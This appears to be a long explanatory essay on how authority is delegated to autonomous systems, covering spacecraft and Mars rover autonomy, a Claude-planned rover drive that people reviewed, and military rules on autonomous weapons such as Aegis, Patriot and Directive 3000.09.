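Sherwood and colleagues report savings of $1 million a year in operating costs. *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, a Space.com article, reports a drop from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, citing the project's leader, Steve Chien. The saving was probably real, but its size is uncertain, and both figures come from the team that built the software.

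The team also reports capturing more than 100 times as many scientific events per megabyte sent to Earth. This figure measures how well the satellite used its radio link but does not count the events it missed, and nobody on Earth can check a picture that the software has deleted. Clouds or heavy smoke could make an early version of the flood detector fail.

By the time NASA retired the satellite in 2017, it had taken 67,104 pictures, according to JPL. Its software had analyzed scenes for events in 1,470 scenarios, 257 of which produced a positive result. Most of the satellite's work was therefore ordinary scheduled photography, where automation saved people effort but made no scientific judgments.

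### Reaching an asteroid

Near an asteroid, a spacecraft may have only minutes or seconds to correct its course. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) lists three missions that relied on on-board guidance to do this: Japan's Hayabusa2, which collected material from the asteroid Ryugu in 2019; NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which did so at Bennu in 2020; and NASA's DART, which deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022.

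| Mission | What people fixed beforehand | What the spacecraft worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Hayabusa2 | The landing site, the descent plan and a reflective marker they had dropped near the site | Its position relative to the marker and its movements over the last few tens of meters |
| OSIRIS-REx | The site, a catalog of landmarks and a map of dangerous areas | Its position, from pictures of the landmarks; corrections to its final maneuvers; whether to back away |
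| DART | The target and the method of steering | Which of two neighboring asteroids was Dimorphos, and the course corrections needed to hit it |

DART was about 11 million kilometers from Earth, so a signal took less than 40 seconds each way. But the spacecraft was moving at about 6 kilometers a second, so it covered more than 400 kilometers during a signal's round trip, and its target, Dimorphos, was only about 160 meters wide.

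People also changed OSIRIS-REx's navigation method while it was at Bennu. The surface was much rockier than expected, and Ono and colleagues note that the team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky and replaced it with the camera method in the table. The spacecraft spent nearly two years at Bennu before collecting its sample, which left time for the change. It had the authority to abandon the sampling attempt but not to choose another site.

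Recent flights have followed the same pattern. NASA's Lucy probe tracked the asteroid Donaldjohanson by itself as it flew past in April 2025. In another test that year, a small satellite called CogniSAT-6 tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead, and JPL's software identified clouds and decided where to point the instrument in less than 90 seconds. *Space AI* (2025) calls the usual arrangement "conservative autonomy", in which software chooses targets or settings within limits people have authorized, as Mars rovers do when selecting rocks. Agia and colleagues knew of no spacecraft that had run a long stretch of a deep-space mission entirely by itself. Ono and colleagues propose that future probes form and test their own hypotheses.

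### Stating intent and reconstructing decisions

Castano and colleagues used an imagined probe to Neptune and Triton to study what a ground team would need for a more independent mission. The team would first have to state its intent in a form the planner could use: goals, their order of importance, ways to measure progress, and the uncertainties the probe might face, such as how often its camera would reset. Ground teams often settle such priorities in discussion without writing them down.

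A copy of the on-board planner would then run on Earth in thousands of simulations, each with different events and delays. The results would show how often each goal succeeded and which cases came close to a limit on power or time. The team could adjust the goals and rerun the simulations before sending anything to the probe.

After a flyby, the team would have to find out what the probe did and why. Engineers on an ordinary mission compare the data with a single prediction, but here they would have thousands, so the proposed tool groups similar predictions and helps the engineers find the group that best matches what happened.

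Some evidence would never reach Earth because the radio link is too slow. If the probe reported seeing no eruptions on Triton, there might have been none, or the detector might be faulty. Castano and colleagues propose software that combines the available data with models of the detector and of Triton to estimate which explanation is more likely.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the idea. Eruptions are visible on 30 percent of passes, a working detector catches 90 percent of them, and a faulty one catches none. Beforehand, the engineers put the chance of a fault at 5 percent. A working detector would report nothing on 73 percent of passes (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), assuming the passes are independent, so after six passes without a detection:

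chance of a fault = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73⁶) ≈ 0.26

After 12 such passes it would be about 70 percent, enough to justify sending some of the raw pictures to Earth.

Six people, two of them from the team that designed the study, tried mock-ups of these tools over three days. In the scenario, they planned for the probe to photograph a new eruption only if the eruption was still active. The researchers then simulated a camera reset, so the camera captured only the less important of the targets already in the plan.

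The participants generally managed the work, but their disagreements changed. They ranked all the observations instead of arguing about which to include because, as one engineer put it, "we're never really sure what's in and out." One scientist felt that a colleague's addition had compromised an observation, whose chance of success fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. Another objected that the early, rough predictions had not shown that the chance of making all three observations they were debating was 2 percent.

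In this arrangement the ground team still sets the priorities, but the probe determines how far down the list it gets. The study was too small, and its tools too unfinished, to show whether a real team would catch a bad decision. Remote Agent's flight offers some practical evidence on this. Its detailed messages let engineers see almost at once that it had stopped carrying out the plan, but one of their displays could not handle missing data and led them to some wrong conclusions.

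### Testing more cases than anyone can run

A planner can produce far more plans than engineers can test. During Remote Agent's planned two-day run, a fault could have forced it to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. Its engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. They found two new errors and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of starting times, so they prepared procedures for such a failure.

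The testers could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems, so they ran most tests on simpler simulators and used the realistic equipment to test the most likely situations and safety. They found more than 800 errors in six months with the simulators. Automatic tests that covered every pair of settings still missed a problem that depended on three factors: the time needed to start the engine, the length of a turn and the time until the next navigation period.

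As the flight approached, the engineers became reluctant to fix errors, because each fix would need testing too. Instead, they often restricted the experiment to avoid situations that would trigger an error. Such limits can give a ground team more confidence than a general claim that the software works, but only about errors the team knows of.

Remote Agent's developers had run the software about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault that stopped the flight test, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. Bernard and colleagues say their tests concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying programs only indirectly. They recommend checking those programs with formal methods, which use mathematics to examine how a program can behave. This is expensive, but missions can reuse the same programs. Two years before the flight, researchers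 who applied such methods to part of Remote Agent had found an error of the same form.

### When the people are on Mars

Gregory Dorais, who worked on Remote Agent, was lead author of the 1998 paper on adjustable autonomy for crewed Mars missions. Astronauts could speak to a rover or a life-support system without delay, while messages from the ground team would take up to 22 minutes to arrive. Dorais and colleagues wanted people to be able to take control at any moment but rarely need to.

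They described several ways a system's autonomy can vary: how complex its commands are, how many of its parts run automatically, how long it works alone, and when it may override manual control. For example, an astronaut could operate one air valve by hand while software ran the rest of the life-support system. If closing the valve would cut off a colleague's oxygen, the designers would have to decide whether the software could override the astronaut.

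A crew also adds a second group of people with authority over the same machines. An engineer on Earth might order a change in response to a reading that an astronaut has already dealt with. The proposal would let both groups adjust the system, but astronauts would need the final say on urgent decisions, because the information behind an order from Earth could be more than 40 minutes old by the time the order arrived.

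## Mars rovers: what the ground team decides and what the rover decides

Signals between Earth and Mars take too long for anyone to steer a rover by joystick, and the ground team usually sends one set of instructions for a whole Martian day, or sol, of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. People have delegated four kinds of decision to NASA's Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, to make while it carries out those instructions: how to get around obstacles, which rocks to measure from a distance, where to measure a rock for longer, and how to use leftover time or energy.

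### One sol from plan to report

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, describe how the ground team makes a strategic plan for the next two or three months, a plan for the next three to five sols, and an exact plan for the next set of commands. For the exact plan, scientists choose the observations they want, and engineers run simulations to find out how many fit.

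On sol 388, in March 2022, Perseverance was crossing the floor of Jezero Crater toward the remains of a river delta. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes this 31-sol journey, during which the team prioritized distance over science. The table shows what the ground team and the rover each decide on a driving day like this one.

| Step | What people decide | What the rover decides |
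|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the last drive | Whether it is safe to drive again ("go" or "no-go") | Nothing |
| First stretch, up to 30 meters | The exact path, drawn from the rover's latest pictures | Whether a fault means it must stop |
| The rest of the drive | Waypoints about 120 meters apart, and areas to avoid | The path from one waypoint to the next |
| Keeping its bearings | How much error in its heading is acceptable | When to stop and measure the Sun's position |
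| End of the drive | The time limit | Whether to stop early because no safe path is left |
| Reporting | Which data to send first | Nothing |

Perseverance drove 257 meters that sol, which took it 249 meters along the planned route. It stopped when the Sun got low enough to shine into the cameras and spoil its navigation images. The analysts gave only one "no-go" in the campaign, after a software fault restarted the rover's computer during a drive.

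Sometimes the planners have to work before the rover's report arrives. They send the previous route again with more waypoints at the end, and the rover continues from the leg it had reached. Perseverance drove 699.9 meters over three sols this way, and the planners didn't know exactly where it was when they added to the route.

### Driving

The driving software, AutoNav, takes a pair of pictures about once every meter and turns them into a height map. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives its range as up to 50 feet (15 meters). AutoNav compares possible paths across the map and picks one that leads toward the waypoint without tilting the rover too far or running it into a rock. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, pauses for about two minutes at each step to do this. Perseverance has a second computer for the pictures and usually keeps moving.

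People set the limits for each drive. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024) lists forbidden areas, maximum wheel slip, a time limit, and thresholds for suspension angle and motor current.

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance set the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026), with a total of 45.22 kilometers. It had used AutoNav to assess the ground on more than 90 percent of that distance, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026). The figure for Curiosity is 6.2 percent (IEEE Spectrum, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026).

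The 90 percent figure slightly overstates how often the rover chose its own path, and 75 percent is a better measure. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the rover did over 90 percent of its driving autonomously, but it breaks down the distance up to December 2025 by driving mode. The rover chose its own way around obstacles for 75 percent of that distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 percent. The higher figure probably includes stretches where AutoNav examined the ground while the rover kept to the path people had drawn. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) fits this reading, since it says that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 percent of the first 17.7 kilometers.

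Letting the rover choose its path has saved time. Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in about a third of the time that earlier NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Its longest drive in one sol, 411.7 meters in June 2025, took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, and the rover steered itself for 403 of those meters (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025).

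A rover's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate as it drives without help. On sol 385 the route ran between two craters that the planners had marked as forbidden. After about 470 meters of driving over three sols, the position estimate was too uncertain for the rover to find a path sure to avoid both areas, and it stopped, as the planners had expected. At that time only people could correct the error, by matching the rover's pictures to maps made from orbit.

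In February 2026 Perseverance did this matching itself, after a drive of 159 meters. The computer it uses for the job has some faulty memory, so engineers programmed the rover to accept a position only if two runs of the program agree to within about 10 centimeters. The first attempt failed, and the next two agreed. If this continues to work, the ground team will be able to plan drives of a kilometer or more.

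### Changing the limits

The ground team also changes AutoNav's limits as it learns more about the terrain. At landing, AutoNav could not take the rover anywhere that would tilt it more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based that number on the worst performance of a Curiosity test vehicle in pure sand. The limit suited the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all. After simulations showed that a higher limit would not harm overall performance, the engineers raised it and prepared changes to the software.

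The new software went into use on Mars in August 2025. Engineers had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment, so they had not finished testing some new features and left those switched off. In the terms used earlier, the rover could perform these actions but had no permission to.

Planners sometimes loosen a limit for a single drive. In late 2024 Perseverance reached ground so featureless that it could not measure its movement by comparing pictures, and its safety rules halted two drives. For the third, the planners switched off the usual rule and required a successful measurement only once every 20 meters. They knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even if its wheels turned that far without moving it forward, and the ground had proved firm.

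*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that AutoNav judges the shape of the ground but not how slippery it is. The researchers used data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving to train a model that estimates from pictures how passable the ground is. They have tested it on a similar rover on Earth. For now, people have to spot dangerous sand. On one slope of about 20 degrees, Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94 percent, so a meter of turning moved it less than 6 centimeters. The scientists gave up on the rocks they had wanted to reach.

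### Choosing rocks to measure

After a long drive, nobody on Earth has seen the rover's new surroundings. Without onboard targeting, a laser instrument that measures spots no bigger than a pinhead would have to fire blindly or wait for the next plan. Software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover pick a target at once.

The AEGIS software looks for rocks in a wide-angle picture, scores them on properties that scientists specify in advance, such as brightness and size, and points the instrument at the best match. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to Opportunity, which detected rocks in its pictures and photographed the interesting ones. Engineers later adapted it to aim Curiosity's laser, and Perseverance also uses AEGIS.

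Raymond Francis and his colleagues reported in 2017 that, over 2.5 kilometers of Curiosity's route, AEGIS selected the kind of material scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 percent without it. This is strong evidence that the software does what scientists ask, although it comes from the team that ran it. It doesn't show how often AEGIS misses rocks that would have interested scientists for reasons they hadn't thought to specify.

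### Measuring one rock for longer

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the end of Perseverance's arm, scans a patch of rock overnight, point by point, to find out which elements the rock contains. A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimeters, measures 2,337 points for 10 seconds each, and takes about ten hours. Longer measurements are more precise, but an extra 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours.

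Lawson and colleagues therefore had PIXL decide during the scan which points deserve the extra 30 seconds. After each short measurement, the software summarizes the X-ray signal as 22 numbers, one for each band of energies. It compares them with patterns that scientists have written for minerals they care about, using this test:

(w · ψ) / (|w| × |ψ|) > β

Here ψ is the list of measured numbers, w is the pattern, and β is a threshold. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the bars mean each list's length as a vector. The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, however strong the signal is.

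Suppose there were only two bands, phosphorus and calcium, and a phosphate mineral had the pattern (3, 4). A point with readings of (6, 8) would score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, and a point with readings of (8, 0) would score 24 / (5 × 8) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, PIXL would spend the extra time only on the first point.

The ground team sets up to 32 rules, limits how the long measurements may follow one another, and fixes a time allowance. In the common scan, the allowance is 22.5 minutes, enough for 45 long measurements. At a chosen point, the total measuring time rises from 10 to 40 seconds, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio because that ratio grows with the square root of time.

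Lawson and colleagues reported that PIXL had used this method in more than 52 scans on Mars and that it reliably chose carbonates, phosphates and a group of minerals called spinels. They can also test a new rule on old scans, because their simulation on Earth reproduces the rover's choices exactly. The delegation is safe because a poor choice wastes 30 seconds and leaves the ordinary scan intact. However, a scan with many matching points could use up its allowance before it reached the best one.

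### Rescheduling leftover time and energy

Planners allow extra time for activities whose length they can't predict. If they reserve three hours for a drive and it takes two, a rover on a fixed timetable waits an hour while its computer drains the battery. JPL engineers wrote an onboard scheduler for Perseverance that can start the next activity early or let the rover sleep.

The ground team sends a list of activities with their priorities, the times when they may run and the energy they need. The rover's scheduler adds activities to the plan in order of priority and leaves out any that no longer fit. It doesn't rearrange activities it has already placed, which keeps the calculation short enough for the rover's slow computer.

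In a hypothetical example, a rover has 300 watt-hours to spare and three activities left, in order of priority: photographing a cliff (100 watt-hours), a long weather measurement (250) and a panorama (150). The scheduler takes them in that order. It schedules the cliff photographs, which leaves 200 watt-hours. The weather measurement needs more than that, so the scheduler adds the panorama instead, even though the scientists ranked it lower. A planner on Earth might have shortened the weather measurement to make it fit.

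Verma and colleagues, who built the scheduler, report that it reduced energy use by up to 20 percent in early tests on Perseverance. That figure is a best case, and they had not yet put the scheduler into regular use.

The possible gains are large because nearly half of the sols in Perseverance's first three science campaigns did not advance the campaign, according to an estimate cited by Lamarre and Kelly.

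### What people have kept

The rover's arm carries heavy tools close to the ground, so people plan its movements in detail. In February 2025 scientists wanted to use the SHERLOC instrument to examine the powder left around a fresh drill hole. The powder formed a cone about 30 millimeters high, and SHERLOC was in focus only within half a millimeter. Tilting the arm to face the side of the cone would often have pushed other tools into the ground. The engineers realized that a flat sensor plate, designed for finding the surface, could press the powder flat. They tried it, took close-up pictures and chose a spot away from the hole. Nobody had planned to use the plate this way, so no list of approved actions would have included it.

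Perseverance can drill a core of rock and seal it in a tube without further help, but people choose the rock. Ono and colleagues note that the rock crumbled to powder on the first attempt. Only eight sample tubes were left in the spring of 2025, so a bad choice risked wasting one of them.

When the ground team chooses a rock, it also decides how much risk to accept. In March 2025 the engineers saw that a rock was more uneven than their guidelines allowed for grinding. The team went ahead because the scientists wanted the rock badly, but the drill slipped and the attempt failed. Four months later, the engineers debated whether a small rock might shift and damage the rover, and decided that the worst likely result was an interrupted job. The rock did shift, but by then the drill had ground a patch deep enough for the scientists to use.

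Recovery from trouble is the third area where people have kept control. In April 2005 Opportunity drove into a sand ripple about 30 centimeters high. It was estimating distance from its wheel turns, so it kept driving as the wheels dug in. The ground team took 39 Martian days to get it out. Engineers buried a test rover's wheels in a sandbox on Earth to find the best way to drive it free. They then sent Opportunity commands for short wheel movements and studied the result of each before sending more. Afterwards they had the rover check for slip during drives so that it would stop sooner.

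A stuck rover can usually wait, unlike a probe flying past a moon, so asking Earth for help only delays it. A wrong move can end the mission. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. It therefore makes sense to let rovers decide when to stop, as they already do, and to leave the rest of the recovery to the ground team.

### Routes planned by a language model

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along routes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned on Earth. In early 2026, NASA announced them as the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. The claim refers to the waypoints, which human planners normally set, since AutoNav had been choosing paths between waypoints for years.

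Claude worked from orbital pictures and slope data. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave it information from years of driving. Claude joined ten-meter segments into a route, criticized and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through the simulator they use every day, which checked more than 500,000 variables.

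People also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides, and the rover planners divided the route more finely there. This seems to conflict with NASA's statement that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, and with its description of a route made "without the input of human route planners".

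The rover's own authority did not change, because it received the same kind of instructions and ran the same software as before. People could still reject the plan, but they let the model write the first draft, which matters a great deal if reviewers usually accept it with small changes. On Miller's scale of delegated authority, the model went from having no part in setting waypoints to recommending them.

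Whether that eventually moves authority depends on how carefully people review the drafts. The planners who corrected the route at the sand ripples had looked at evidence the model lacked. Two drives can't show whether reviewers would keep looking as closely after a hundred good routes. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but reviewers may also have less time to look. Maimone and colleagues report that over about 15 months, 25 people left the team that drives the rover and runs its arm, reducing the team's size by 53 percent, and that budget cuts allowed the mission to replace only 40 percent of them.

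### What the rover's operators would need

Chan and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of them also on Perseverance, to find out how a more independent rover could learn what its operators want. They found that operators work out what they want gradually, through repeated exchanges between scientists and engineers. Much of the staff's effort goes into explaining one group's reasons to another, pointing out early what won't fit, and proposing compromises. One interviewee said the purpose of planning was that "everybody has had a voice". Managers created some of the coordinating jobs months after operations had begun, once they saw the need.

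A list of priorities leaves out most of this. One interviewee described telling colleagues that an observation mattered because the team would need it for a decision the next morning. If the onboard scheduler had only a high priority number, it might postpone the observation until the afternoon, too late for that decision. Someone would have to enter the deadline too, and would first have to notice that colleagues had been taking it for granted.

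The interviews were few, nearly all with JPL staff, and took place before Perseverance had driven far on its own. They still suggest that, before delegating more, operators would want a way to state the reasons for a request, early warning of the resources it will use, and prompt news when the plan changes.

Operators would also need to learn why the rover did what it did. Lamarre and Kelly compare rovers with the Apollo astronauts, who told mission control about surprises on the Moon and explained their decisions so that people on the ground could give useful advice. Perseverance's operators learn only from the data they requested. During the journey to the delta, details of AutoNav's path choices had only medium priority for transmission and often did not reach Earth before the team had to plan the next drive.

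## Military rules on who may grant a weapon system independence

Armed forces put in writing who may change a weapon's limits because a wrong limit can kill people, while the worst likely result when Perseverance's planners loosen a limit for a single drive is a damaged rover. In the United States, senior officials review the most independent weapons before the services develop or field them. The commander on the spot then decides how much of that independence to use.

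### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can engage many aircraft and missiles at once. The US Navy developed it for attacks that might leave a crew only seconds to respond. Public descriptions list four operating modes but name them differently. The table follows Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons.

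| Mode | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts and supports the crew | Takes the steps that lead to firing |
| Semi-automatic | Works out how to engage a target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM (for "Standard Missile") | Handles most of the engagement | Must still act before a missile launches |
| Auto-special | Fires at whatever meets conditions approved in advance | Can stop it |

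The important change comes between the last two modes. If the crew do nothing, the ship fires in auto-special but not in auto SM. The same change occurs between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The approved conditions are called doctrine statements. Each is an if-then rule that sets how the system responds to a certain kind of contact behaving in a certain way in a certain area. In Scharre's account, the crew prepare and test statements for the region and the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. The crew can then switch each statement on and off as needed. A separate switch can prevent any launch, whatever the statements allow. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, describes the general practice without naming Aegis, saying that people insert doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

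A doctrine statement is a policy in KAoS's sense, and investigators can name the person who wrote it. Progent lets a language model write most of its rules, but an officer on an Aegis ship has approved each doctrine statement and answers for it. According to Naval Postgraduate School slides on unmanned systems, naval forces can only give mission orders that legally culpable people can understand and that robots can then carry out reliably and safely. An if-then rule is short enough for those people to understand.

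The captain approves the rule, but software usually supplies the facts that the rule depends on. If the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, a sensible rule can allow a launch that the captain would never have ordered. People make that kind of mistake too. In July 1988 the captain of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* gave the order to shoot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

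### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army and its allies use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires at targets that its software classifies as threats unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the criteria for that classification were too broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no wider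 picture of the airspace to check the classification against. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

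Ten days later a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, Patriot units were by then keeping their launchers on standby, so that the automatic mode could not fire until a person made them ready. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was still in automatic mode, it fired at once, without an order to fire.

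In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, automatic mode already permitted the launch, and standby only made it impossible. The officer meant to prepare for a decision, but the order removed the last obstacle to a launch the software had already decided on. The order increased the system's independence, though no one treated it as a grant of independence.

A Defense Science Board task force on Patriot reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties, a rate that few tests would have revealed. The task force found that the system operated largely automatically because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's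 major actions.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, went further, arguing that automation had turned the crews into monitors without their training giving them the expertise to tell when the software was wrong. Together, the reviews suggest that crews formally had a veto but that a typical crew had little chance of using it well, because it had too little time and got most of its information about the target from the software it was supposed to check. Better identification signals would probably have saved the Tornado whatever the operators' role, so the crews' position was one of several causes.

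### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's general rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces to Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25 of that year. It sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Definition | Approval |
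|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | No senior review, provided the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs | No senior review for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as protecting a crewed ship or a base from incoming missiles |
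| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Senior review, with a few exceptions such as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous weapons, and they also need the senior review unless they fall under the exceptions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before development starts. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Deputy Secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

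Aegis and Patriot fit the middle category, and their defensive work falls under its exception to senior review. The exception makes sense because a crew under missile attack has no time to select each target. But it also covers the kind of use in which Patriot crews killed three allied airmen, so senior reviewers would not have examined whether the crews' veto was workable. Commanders and testers would have had to do that under the directive's general requirements.

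The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain who approves and activates a doctrine statement exercises some judgment without choosing any particular target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it doesn't require a "human in the loop" either, and that the phrase never appears in the department's policy.

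Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down rockets over the sea and one that guards a crowded street need different supervision. But the vague wording also leaves the decision to the officials who apply it. Other governments use wording that is no more exact. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

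The categories rate a whole weapon, which is close to what the Defense Science Board disliked about levels, and they fit weapons with several modes poorly. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The Altius has the self-sufficiency of an autonomous weapon and, by its owners' choice, the self-directedness of a semi-autonomous one. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any that also have an autonomous mode, so officials can't avoid the review by promising to leave that mode off.

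Selecting a target is also hard to distinguish from selecting a group. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose, because the software has to determine what still matches the description the commander approved.

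Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, which meant either that no proposal had needed one or that officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The 2023 text of the directive added a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the review, and Breaking Defense reports that supporters saw these as help rather than as new restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons, though it accepted that the department was serious about having a process.

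### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due by September 3, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one publicly available.

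Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to US service members. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets.

The memorandum also covers the companies that make the software, which could change a system's independence themselves and which earlier rules largely left out. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The background was a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.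 The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March.

Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability inside the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. If a vendor could remotely lower a weapon's independence, a commander would be responsible for a system that someone else could change during battle. But preventing vendors from doing this also removes a limit that did not depend on the commander's judgment.

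Other documents point towards more independence. The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. People overseeing such systems could veto an action but would not have to approve it first, as was the case for the Patriot crews. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

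The department is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, which gives it a strong interest in quick approvals. It is not yet clear how much say it will have in them.

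Approving a weapon's limits also helps only if somebody checks afterwards that the weapon keeps to them, because a supervisor who is supposed to withdraw its permission when it misbehaves has to know that it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the military's AI projects in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the report's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said that its requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles are guidance and separate from Directive 3000.09, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small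 share of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February.

### Working agreements

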